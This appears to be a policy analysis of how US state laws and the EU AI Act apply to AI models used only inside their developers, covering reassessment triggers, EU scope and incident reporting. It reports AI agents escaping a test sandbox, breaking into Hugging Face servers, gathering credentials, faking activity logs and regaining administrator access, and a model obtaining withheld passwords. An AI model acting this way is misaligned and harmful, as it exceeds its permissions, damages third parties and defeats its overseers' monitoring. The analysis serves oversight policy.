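Lawmakers could tie assessment to several other events. Some that outsiders can easily observe have little to do with danger, and others that are more closely related to it are visible only inside the company.

| Event | Who can observe it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Anyone | Start using a new model just after the date |
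| First internal use | Staff, from access logs | Call early use "testing", or keep retraining a model already in use |
| "Extensive" internal use | Staff who know the developer's definition | Choose a definition that is hard to meet |
| A compute threshold | The developer and perhaps its cloud provider | Use more efficient methods, or split the work between models |
| A capability threshold | Whoever runs the tests | Test rarely, or train the model to get a suitable score |
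| New tools or permissions | The developer's security staff | Grant broad permissions at the start |
| A "material" change, as the developer defines it | The developer | Make many small changes |

A calendar date is the only event in the table that a regulator can observe without help, but models do not improve on a quarterly schedule. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of mostly software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At the reported rate, the length of task the best model can handle would grow by about 78% between quarterly summaries (2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.78), for example from ten hours to almost 18. Between yearly audits, it would grow about tenfold.

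This calculation shows how quickly a truthful summary can go out of date. To keep growth in task length between reports below 10%, developers would have to report about every two weeks. However, the trend is across successive models, so it does not predict how much one company's internal model will improve in a given quarter, and a 78% increase in task length does not mean a 78% increase in risk.

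Someone could check the date of a model's first internal use in an access log, but an assessment at that point may come too early to reveal much. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, missed behavior that appeared in long working sessions. A second assessment would be needed after staff had gained some experience with the model.

Kwon and Casper suggest a compute threshold, under which the rules would apply once a developer had used a set total amount of computing power to run a model. This is harder to argue about than a word such as "extensive", and it would also limit how long a thief or malicious employee had to exploit a model before the rules applied. But the rules could then cover a harmless model that used a great deal of computing power and not a dangerous one that used little. A capability threshold is more closely tied to danger, provided the tests are good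 and the developer makes a serious effort to find out what the model can do.

New tools and permissions deserve more attention than they get in the state laws. The same model is more dangerous if it can start training runs than if it can only answer questions. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for developers of general-purpose models, lists access to additional tools as one example of a change that can require an updated safety report. Such a change would normally leave a record, because somebody has to grant the permission. But early versions of Mythos Preview gained access without anyone granting permission, by obtaining passwords that had been withheld from them. A rule tied to new permissions would not have required a new assessment in that case.

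### How small changes add up

Under the EU Code, developers should also update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their earlier case that the model is safe. Developers make this judgment themselves, and Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could treat each change as immaterial even if the changes together transformed the model.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer of the internal model L-7, treats an update as material only if it raises a test score by at least 5% over the previous version. L-7 starts with a score of 50, and Larkspur makes ten updates that each raise the score by 4%. The score is 52 after the first update and about 74 after the tenth. The total increase is 1.04^10 - 1, or 48%, but Larkspur's rule never requires a new assessment.

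Comparing each version with the last one Larkspur assessed, instead of the one before it, would fix this. Two updates would together raise the score by about 8%, so the second would require a reassessment. Larkspur could no longer avoid the rule just by splitting an improvement into small updates, though it could still choose a test that barely registered the improvement.

The American state laws do not contain even the weaker version of this rule for internal use. Kwon and Casper read the laws as letting developers define which changes to a model require disclosure. But in the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026), a developer's test for whether it has "substantially modified" a model applies to the public reports it must issue when it deploys a model. Deployment means giving a third party access. California and Illinois have similar rules. A developer could therefore retrain an internal-only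 model every day without ever having to decide whether it had substantially modified it.

### The case against tighter triggers

Frequent reassessment would take a lot of time. Suppose Larkspur made 30 snapshots of L-7 in six weeks and had to hold each one back for a 24-hour review like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. If the reviewers examined one snapshot at a time, they would need 30 of the 42 days. Staff could keep using older snapshots in the meantime, so research would slow down but not stop. The reviewers would also spend most of their time on minor updates, leaving less for important changes.

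Some of the delayed work would be safety research. Researchers sometimes build flawed models on purpose to study how they fail, and a rule triggered by first internal use would apply to these models too unless the law exempted them. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that strict boundaries could discourage useful experiments. But if the exemption for research were broad, a developer could claim it for almost any internal use.

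Tighter triggers could also lead developers to test less. If a high score obliged a developer to stop and write a report, the developer would have a reason not to run the test. Requiring the test on fixed dates would help, but the developer might then put as little effort into it as possible.

Another objection is that a legislature insisting on continuous reassessment might end up with no law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the policy research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, although waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. The risk of entrenchment is a good reason not to write a particular test score into a statute, but it is a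 weaker objection to rules that a regulator can revise. New York's office already has the power to make rules.

In response to the complaint about cost, Kwon and Casper argue that developers already follow safety and security requirements for the models they release, and could extend these to comparable internal models without inventing new ones. This argument is persuasive for a model that a developer uses for months, but less so for a snapshot that the developer replaces after two days.

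Most of these objections are to frequent assessments and apply much less to keeping records. A developer could, with little effort, keep a dated log of new versions, permissions and test scores, and reassess a model only when the total change since the last assessment passed a set limit. Kwon and Casper include continuous logging among their options, but note that someone with technical expertise would have to interpret the logs. Illinois' auditors must have experience of working with such experts, so from 2028 they would be well placed to get the logs interpreted. However, the Illinois law does not require developers to keep such a log.

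## Whether EU law reaches models that are never released

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act does not explicitly refer to internal use. Its safety duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether a developer can do that without offering the model to anyone outside the company.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house. She starts from OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Pistillo goes through the relevant provisions one by one and also thinks the EU AI Act covers most internal use, but he describes the question as open.

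### Models and systems

The Act regulates models separately from AI systems, which combine a model with components such as an interface, tools and access to data. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to a "provider" (usually the developer) that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service in the Union. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

Under the AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives its staff in Dublin a new coding agent has fairly clearly put a system into service. The Act has no matching phrase about own use for the model inside the agent. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

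A developer could accept that the Act covers its internal system and still owe no safety assessment, because the assessment duties apply to models, not systems. They cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The Act's rules for a system depend mainly on what people use it for, and few would apply to a system that only writes research code.

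### How the Act could cover an internal model

Pistillo's main argument for coverage relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles. According to the recital, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Pistillo reasons that a developer that wants to use a model internally will almost always connect it to tools and give it permissions, because staff can do little with a bare model. This makes the model part of a system, and giving that system to staff in the Union puts it into service. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market, so Article 2(1)(a) applies to it. Only a model that the developer had not yet integrated into any working system would fall outside it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because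 the Act would apply to internal systems containing weaker, specialized models but not to those containing the most capable ones.

However, Recital 97 also provides that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but leaves it out of his conclusion, which treats integration into a system as enough for the duties to apply. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception overrides the rule about integration. If so, the Act would exempt many internal models even when they run inside elaborate agentic systems.

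A developer could also object that a recital can help explain an article but cannot rewrite it. Pistillo relies on this principle when he rejects a generous reading of the recital on scientific research. The legislature wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence, so there is a good case that it meant to treat them differently. Pistillo tentatively suggests that it may have seen no need to add the words because integration would already bring models within the law's scope. That is possible, but the omission is weak evidence for it.

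The European Commission has taken a position between these two readings. In its explanation of its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it counts a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

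This wording turns the exception in Recital 97 into a test for coverage. The exception applies only if the process is not essential and does not affect anyone's rights. The Commission treats a model that fails either condition as covered by the rule. That does not follow automatically, since a model can fall outside both the exception and the rule. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it will enforce the Act on the basis of the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees may have to challenge a fine in court to settle the question.

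Pistillo considers an even broader reading, in which giving a model to one's own staff counts as placing it on the market. An EU law on deforestation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, and the term might have the same meaning in the AI Act. He doubts this reading, because it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It also strains the ordinary meaning of "market".

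Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers outside the Union if their AI system's output is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. This provision has the widest geographical reach, but it applies only to systems. Using a system's output in the Union does not clearly count as putting the system into service there, so it is doubtful that Recital 97 would bring the model under the Act. The Act might therefore cover the foreign system without requiring anyone to assess the model inside it.

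### The exclusions for research and development

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" it and put it into service. If this exclusion covered AI research in general, it would exempt much of the internal use that matters most.

Pistillo thinks it is much narrower. Another recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. He separates the two by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research can include scaling up a factory process. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. A deliberately flawed model that researchers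 build to study how models fail would probably count as scientific, but a model that helps a developer use its chips more efficiently would not.

The analogy with chemicals has limits, most of which Pistillo acknowledges. Size is a poor test of whether work is scientific research, because the Large Hadron Collider is research on an enormous scale. Nobody has proposed an AI equivalent of the one-tonne threshold for chemicals. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also an imperfect test, because a general discovery about training may end up in next year's product.

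But even without the analogy, the exclusion would be narrow because of the words "specifically" and "sole". A frontier model that its developer trained for many tasks and uses to write code, check security and evaluate other models does not have scientific research as its only purpose, however one defines science. The unreleased research version of Claude that found a new mathematical bound would be a harder case if Anthropic had trained and used it only for mathematics. Pistillo also leaves open whether a developer could claim the exclusion for a research-only system built around a general-purpose model.

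Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity "regarding" a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer might argue that an internal-only model never leaves this stage. Pistillo replies that Article 2(8) covers only work on a model before anyone, including its developer, deploys it, so it would exempt training a model but not using the finished model to do other work. Kwon and Casper also doubt that the article exempts internal deployment.

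This reading of Article 2(8) is persuasive, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives developers a better argument. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This phrase concerns what a model is used for, so Pistillo's distinction between working on a model and working with it helps less here. A developer could argue that a model it uses only for AI research, and never sells, is not a general-purpose model under the Act.

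The exemption for research, development and prototyping may not cover models used internally. Recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities, so a model that also handled security or legal work would lose it. The exemption would also end as soon as staff started using an internal system that includes the model, if integrating the model into that system counts as placing it on the market, but whether it does is disputed.

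*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a September 2026 statement from the Commission that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. A developer therefore cannot wait until release to begin assessing a model that it will sell in Europe, but the statement does not settle whether the same duty covers a model that is never released.

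The statement does not establish that the same duty applies to a model that is never placed on the market. The Act defines a provider of a model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. Once a model is within the Act, the duties apply from the start of its training, but the Commission did not explain what brings an internal-only model within the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) had already noted that the final guidelines do not significantly explain duties before market placement, although the Commission had promised to explain them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on models that developers are still testing.

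### Three uses of one model

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer of L-6 and L-7, trains another model, L-8, from scratch with more than 10^25 operations and never intends to let anyone else use it. How the Act applies depends on what Larkspur does with the model and where.

If L-8 only writes research code in California, for staff in California, the Act probably does not apply, because Larkspur has not put a system into service in the Union and nobody there uses the output. This is less certain if Larkspur uses the code to train a product that it sells in Europe. The output then arguably reaches the Union inside the product, but that reading would extend the Act to almost any software tool, anywhere in the world, that contributed to a product sold in Europe. The Commission might have a better argument that writing the training code is an internal process essential to the product. That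 argument would be more convincing for code the product depends on than for code from a failed experiment.

If staff in Larkspur's Dublin office use the same model for the same work, the company has very probably put a system into service in the Union. Pistillo would conclude that the Act covers L-8 as well. On the Commission's reading, coverage would still depend on whether the work was essential to a product or affected people's rights, and research code may do neither. If managers in Dublin also used L-8 to rate employees' performance, that would affect the employees' rights, and the Commission would have much firmer grounds for concluding that the Act applies.

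Larkspur could avoid the question of whether EU law applies by denying its European staff access to L-8, but this would not make the model safer. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear, so the restriction might not even be necessary if L-8 ran on American servers while engineers in Dublin typed the prompts.

Suppose L-8 reads billions of web pages and removes unsuitable ones from the training data for a product that Larkspur sells in the EU. The Commission would probably consider this covered. Filtering training data is part of making the product, and the web pages are likely to contain personal information about Europeans, so filtering them may also affect those people's rights. Larkspur could reply that the filtering was useful but not "essential", because it could have used a different filter. Few internal uses would qualify if "essential" means that the product could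 not exist without the process, but many would if it means an ordinary and important part of production.

| Use of L-8 | Does the Act cover the system? | Does it cover the model? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes research code only in California | Probably not | Probably not | Whether the code is essential to a product sold in the EU |
| Writes the same code for staff in Dublin | Very probably | Unsettled | Whether the exception for internal processes overrides the rule on integration |
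| Filters training data for a product sold in the EU | Depends on where Larkspur runs it and where people use its output | Probably, on the Commission's reading | What "essential" means, and whether the filtering affects rights in the Union |

### What the AI Office would receive

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, contains most of the detail about what developers send to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. A developer that has not signed must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

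The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires two kinds of document. The Safety and Security Framework describes a developer's general approach to severe risks, much like the frameworks the American state laws require. A Model Report describes one model and what the developer found when it assessed the risks.

| | Framework | Model Report |
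|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer's methods for all its models | A particular model |
| Deadline | Four weeks after the developer notifies the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before market placement | Market placement |
| Typical contents | Risk levels the developer will accept; safeguards it will need at each level; when it expects to reach the next level; who is responsible | How the developer has used the model; which versions exist; how it assessed and reduced the risks; plans for further development |
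| Value for verification | Outsiders can compare it with what the developer later does | Outsiders can compare it with test records and the model itself |

The framework must take account of models that the developer is using or still developing, as well as those it sells. It must also set "trigger points" for lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can depend on, for example, the amount of training, access to new tools or which users have access, so a developer could choose to test a model when it gives staff access. But the developer chooses the triggers, and the tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

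A full assessment is due at least before a model is placed on the market. If internal use does not count as placement, an internal-only model may never reach that deadline, and the AI Office may never receive a Model Report on it. If internal use does count, the full assessment and the report would be due before that use began. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened to staff six weeks before announcing it, this could make the deadline six weeks earlier, when Anthropic knew much less about the model's behavior.

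The Model Reports required by the Code could reveal a good deal about internal work. Under Measure 7.1, a developer must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also describe the versions that have been or will be made available on the market "and/or used", and how their risks and safeguards differ. Measure 7.3 requires it to describe in general terms how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models or systems.

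In a Model Report on its public model L-6, Larkspur would therefore have to disclose that L-6 evaluates other models or writes their training code. If it planned to use L-8 to improve L-6, it would have to mention this too, at least in general terms. The AI Office could learn from this that L-8 existed. However, a developer could probably satisfy the requirement by referring to "other internal models" without giving their names, number or test scores. And if Larkspur did not plan to use L-8 to improve L-6, Measure 7.3 would not require it to mention L-8.

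### When a developer must notify the Commission

Article 52 of the Act could reveal a model's existence much earlier. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after a general-purpose model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers usually plan large training runs in advance, so the duty can apply before training has finished, and long before release.

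None of the three state laws requires anything similar for an individual model. A provider may argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its training suggests, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

It is less clear whether a developer with no plan to release a model must notify the European Commission about it. The Commission says that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", which could include an internal-only model, but elsewhere on the same page it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The Act's definition of a provider supports the narrower wording. On that reading, Larkspur would not be L-8's provider under the Act, and would not have to notify the Commission about it, unless using L-8 internally counted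 as placing it on the market.

The early deadline is some evidence for the broader reading, because the Commission would lose much of the benefit of early notice if developers could wait until they had decided what to sell. But the narrower reading still allows for early notice of models that developers already intend to release, and it fits the definitions better. A developer with no plan to release a model therefore probably does not have to notify the Commission, unless it uses the model internally in a way that the Commission treats as placing it on the market.

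This leaves room for avoidance, because outsiders can't easily check a developer's plans. Anthropic has said that it does not intend to release Model 2. A less honest developer could say the same of every large training run and notify the Commission only after choosing which model to sell. The Commission could then ask for internal planning documents from the time of the training run, but by then the weeks when notice is most useful would have passed. A simple solution would be to require any company that already sells a model above the threshold in the EU to notify the Commission of every new model above it, whatever the company plans to do with the new model.

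### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published just before enforcement began. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office can also fine a provider for refusing to answer a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

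The AI Office could use test records to check whether a developer assessed a model on time. If it also had access to the model, it could repeat some of the tests and begin to judge whether the assessment was accurate. No other regulator covered so far, including California's Cal OES, has this combination of powers. Whether the AI Office can use these powers on a model that its developer has never released depends on the same argument about scope.

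The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were not simple. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received one. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

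According to Soares, the requests focused on how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after market placement. The monitoring questions concern only models already on the market. The questions about testing and security could produce information about internal models, especially those about security, because a thief might prefer an unreleased model to a public one. But no published account mentions a question asking companies to list the models they use only internally. Asking this would be the most direct way to find out what exists, and a company would take a far greater risk by answering falsely than by staying silent.

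The Office would also need enough staff to examine the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, or no more than one or two for each company that received a request. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended in 2025 that the Office expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office. They proposed a separate unit to do this, which would be particularly useful for internal models.

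The number of staff is an imperfect measure of what the Office can do. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and can concentrate on the few companies that train the most capable models. But repeating a developer's evaluations of one frontier model can take a specialist team weeks, and the Office must also supervise the companies' public models, which have far more users.

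### Reaching an unreleased model through a public one

The AI Office may be able to learn about some unreleased models without establishing that EU law covers internal deployment. Every leading developer that sells a model in the EU is already a provider, and the Office can ask it about that model. Whether those questions can extend to an unreleased model depends partly on whether it counts as the same model as the one being sold.

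Under the Commission's guidelines, which Orrick summarizes, later development from the same pre-training run does not create a new model. Larkspur made L-7 by training L-6 further. If L-6 is on the EU market, L-7 is legally a version of L-6, even though Larkspur has never let anyone else use it and gives it a different name. The Office could therefore ask for L-7's test results when supervising L-6. The rule also makes Measure 7.1 more useful, because Larkspur would have to describe L-7 as a version it uses.

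This could bring many models used only inside their developers under EU law. Developers often make several snapshots and specialized versions from one pre-training run, including "helpful-only" versions. A developer that released one of them in Europe could not easily claim that the others were unrelated. It might still argue that the Office was entitled only to information relevant to the released version's risks, but the Code's references to the "entire model lifecycle" make this argument fairly weak.

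L-8 is different because Larkspur trained it from scratch. To ask about L-8, the Office would need to show a connection with a product that the Act covers. If L-8 filtered the training data for L-6 or wrote its training code, the Office could reasonably ask how Larkspur knew that L-8 had not introduced faults. Article 91 allows the Office to request whatever information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and it is hard to assess L-6 properly without knowing about the tools that produced it. If L-8 worked only on unrelated research, Larkspur would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

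Even where the Office can ask about an unreleased model, it may be unable to examine it. The Office could justify asking about L-8's effect on L-6 as part of a request for information about L-6. It would need a bolder interpretation of the Act to demand access to L-8 itself, because its power to evaluate applies to general-purpose models that the Act covers. Larkspur might hand over a document describing L-8's tests but refuse to let the Office repeat them.

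The Office's power to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market would also have little effect on a model that was never on it. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs, but he described the power of recall as applying to "dangerous models placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider could respond to an intervention by saying it had shut down the model and was using another. For an internal-only model, the Office might have no independent way to check either claim.

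## Incident reports and the models that broke into Hugging Face

Developers must report some kinds of failure to the authorities even if they never release the model responsible. An incident report could therefore reveal a model that appeared in no summary and fell under no market rule. An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. An unreleased model did most of the damage, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

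### The breach and who noticed it

The fullest account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report the company published with it on August 26. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with fewer safeguards than customers get. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several other services.

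An internal-only research model had the largest role. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, did not intend to release it, and let only a small number of staff use it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use, had a smaller role. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied some private data to a public page. Later, a different internal-only model used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services.

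| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the evaluation, but they advise that it can continue |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline; the tests resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | The models break into Hugging Face |
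| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI prompts a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face told the public about the breach before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left elsewhere. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had, which Willison (2026) points out as odd in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

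Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. But it would not have learned from the address which model was responsible, or that OpenAI had an unreleased model of this kind.

### Which rules covered the breach

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" (the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the definitions). New York and the EU impose their own reporting duties. The table shows how each of these rules applies to the breach.

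| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, resulting in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | No, as there was no known injury |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | 15 days after discovery | Almost certainly not |
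| SB 53: loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | No, as there was no known injury |
| SB 53: deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk; evaluations designed to elicit this are exempt | 15 days after discovery | Arguable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much the same as under SB 53 | 72 hours | Not in force in July 2026; otherwise arguable |
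| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident at any stage of a model's life, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, once the developer knows its model was involved | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol; unsettled for the internal-only model |

California also sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

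The breach resembled the second kind of incident in its nature but not in its scale. SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But no published account of the breach suggests deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk. The definition of an incident does not repeat those thresholds, but reading it to cover any harm from such conduct is strained, because a risk of catastrophe has not materialized if there was no catastrophe.

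OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, and calls the episode a "warning shot". But the episode does not qualify as the third kind of incident, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. According to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the breach fell outside the existing rules.

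However, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), an announcement by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met SB 53's existing threshold. Her December bill would widen the law's definition to cover the summer's incidents and shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

### The words that decide the case

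Her doubt is reasonable because the fourth kind of incident requires deception but not injury, and there is some evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that METR, which investigated the models' behavior with another research organization, Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive anyone who relies on it. The agents' messages to each other are weaker evidence because, although the agents used a channel that OpenAI had not meant to provide, its staff had seen some of this activity by late May.

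The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to agents trying to cheat on a test. It could argue that an agent that faked a record to get a better score was not trying to defeat oversight. That argument would be weaker if the agent faked the record to keep access it was not supposed to have.

SB 53's exemption for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to see whether models could attack the software it gave them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which overstates the exemption. The article also points out that nobody told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

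The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute does not specify the baseline for this increase. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before July, the increase seems substantial, because models with no human direction had obtained administrator-level access inside another company. If the comparison is with a danger of mass death or billion-dollar damage, OpenAI could reply that its agents were trying to get test answers and did nothing that suggested harm on that scale.

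OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about customers' use, but it is little evidence about the risk from internal use, because the models in the breach ran without those protections.

For all four kinds of incident, SB 53 requires a report only if the model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 training operations. It encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models. OpenAI describes the internal-only model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish that either model exceeded the threshold.

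If the model did pass the threshold, the case for a duty to report is stronger than the state's answer suggests, though a developer could honestly disagree. Outsiders can debate whether this incident was reportable because OpenAI published the facts. When a developer decides that an incident is not reportable and doesn't disclose it, outsiders usually won't know there was a decision to question.

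### When the deadline starts

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and OpenAI discovered this one in stages. If the count starts on July 20, when OpenAI linked the breach to its models, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. If it starts on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, the deadline would have been July 20. If it starts with the alert on June 27, the deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the break-in.

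The earlier dates are harder to defend legally, because the worst conduct had not yet happened. They also raise the question of whose knowledge counts. In June, responders worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not appreciate its significance in early July. If a company "discovers" an incident only when its leaders understand it, poor internal communication can postpone the deadline.

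Even a prompt report could be short. The reporting rules, also reproduced by Counsel Stack, require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. Cal OES would have learned from the last item that some kind of internal use was involved, but the developer would not have had to name the model or provide any test results.

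LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. OpenAI was able to connect its own alert to Hugging Face's breach using preserved files. A developer that routinely deleted such files might never have made the connection, and so might never have known it had an incident to report.

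### New York and the EU

The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on July 23 if counted from OpenAI's discovery on July 20, but the act was not yet in force. The shorter deadline would also make no difference if the incident fell outside the act's definition. Because the amended act closely follows SB 53, that would probably depend on the same words about deception and catastrophic risk. OpenAI might also argue that the internal-only model had no connection with New York.

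The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits these facts much better. Developers promise to track and report serious incidents along a model's entire lifecycle, so an incident during testing can count. A serious cybersecurity breach qualifies even without any injury, and the Code specifically mentions cyberattacks. The initial report is due within five days after the developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadline would have been July 25. Developers must later supply the chain of events and what they know of the root cause, including any failure of their safeguards. These details are far more useful for checking an earlier assessment than the short statement California requires.

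It is disputed whether EU law covers models that a developer never places on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market, it probably had to report Sol's role, and it could hardly explain the events without mentioning the other model. If Sol had not been involved, the AI Office might have had no clear right to a report.

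The Commission could not yet enforce these duties in July, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report under the Code. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include the AI Office.

### Other incidents of 2026

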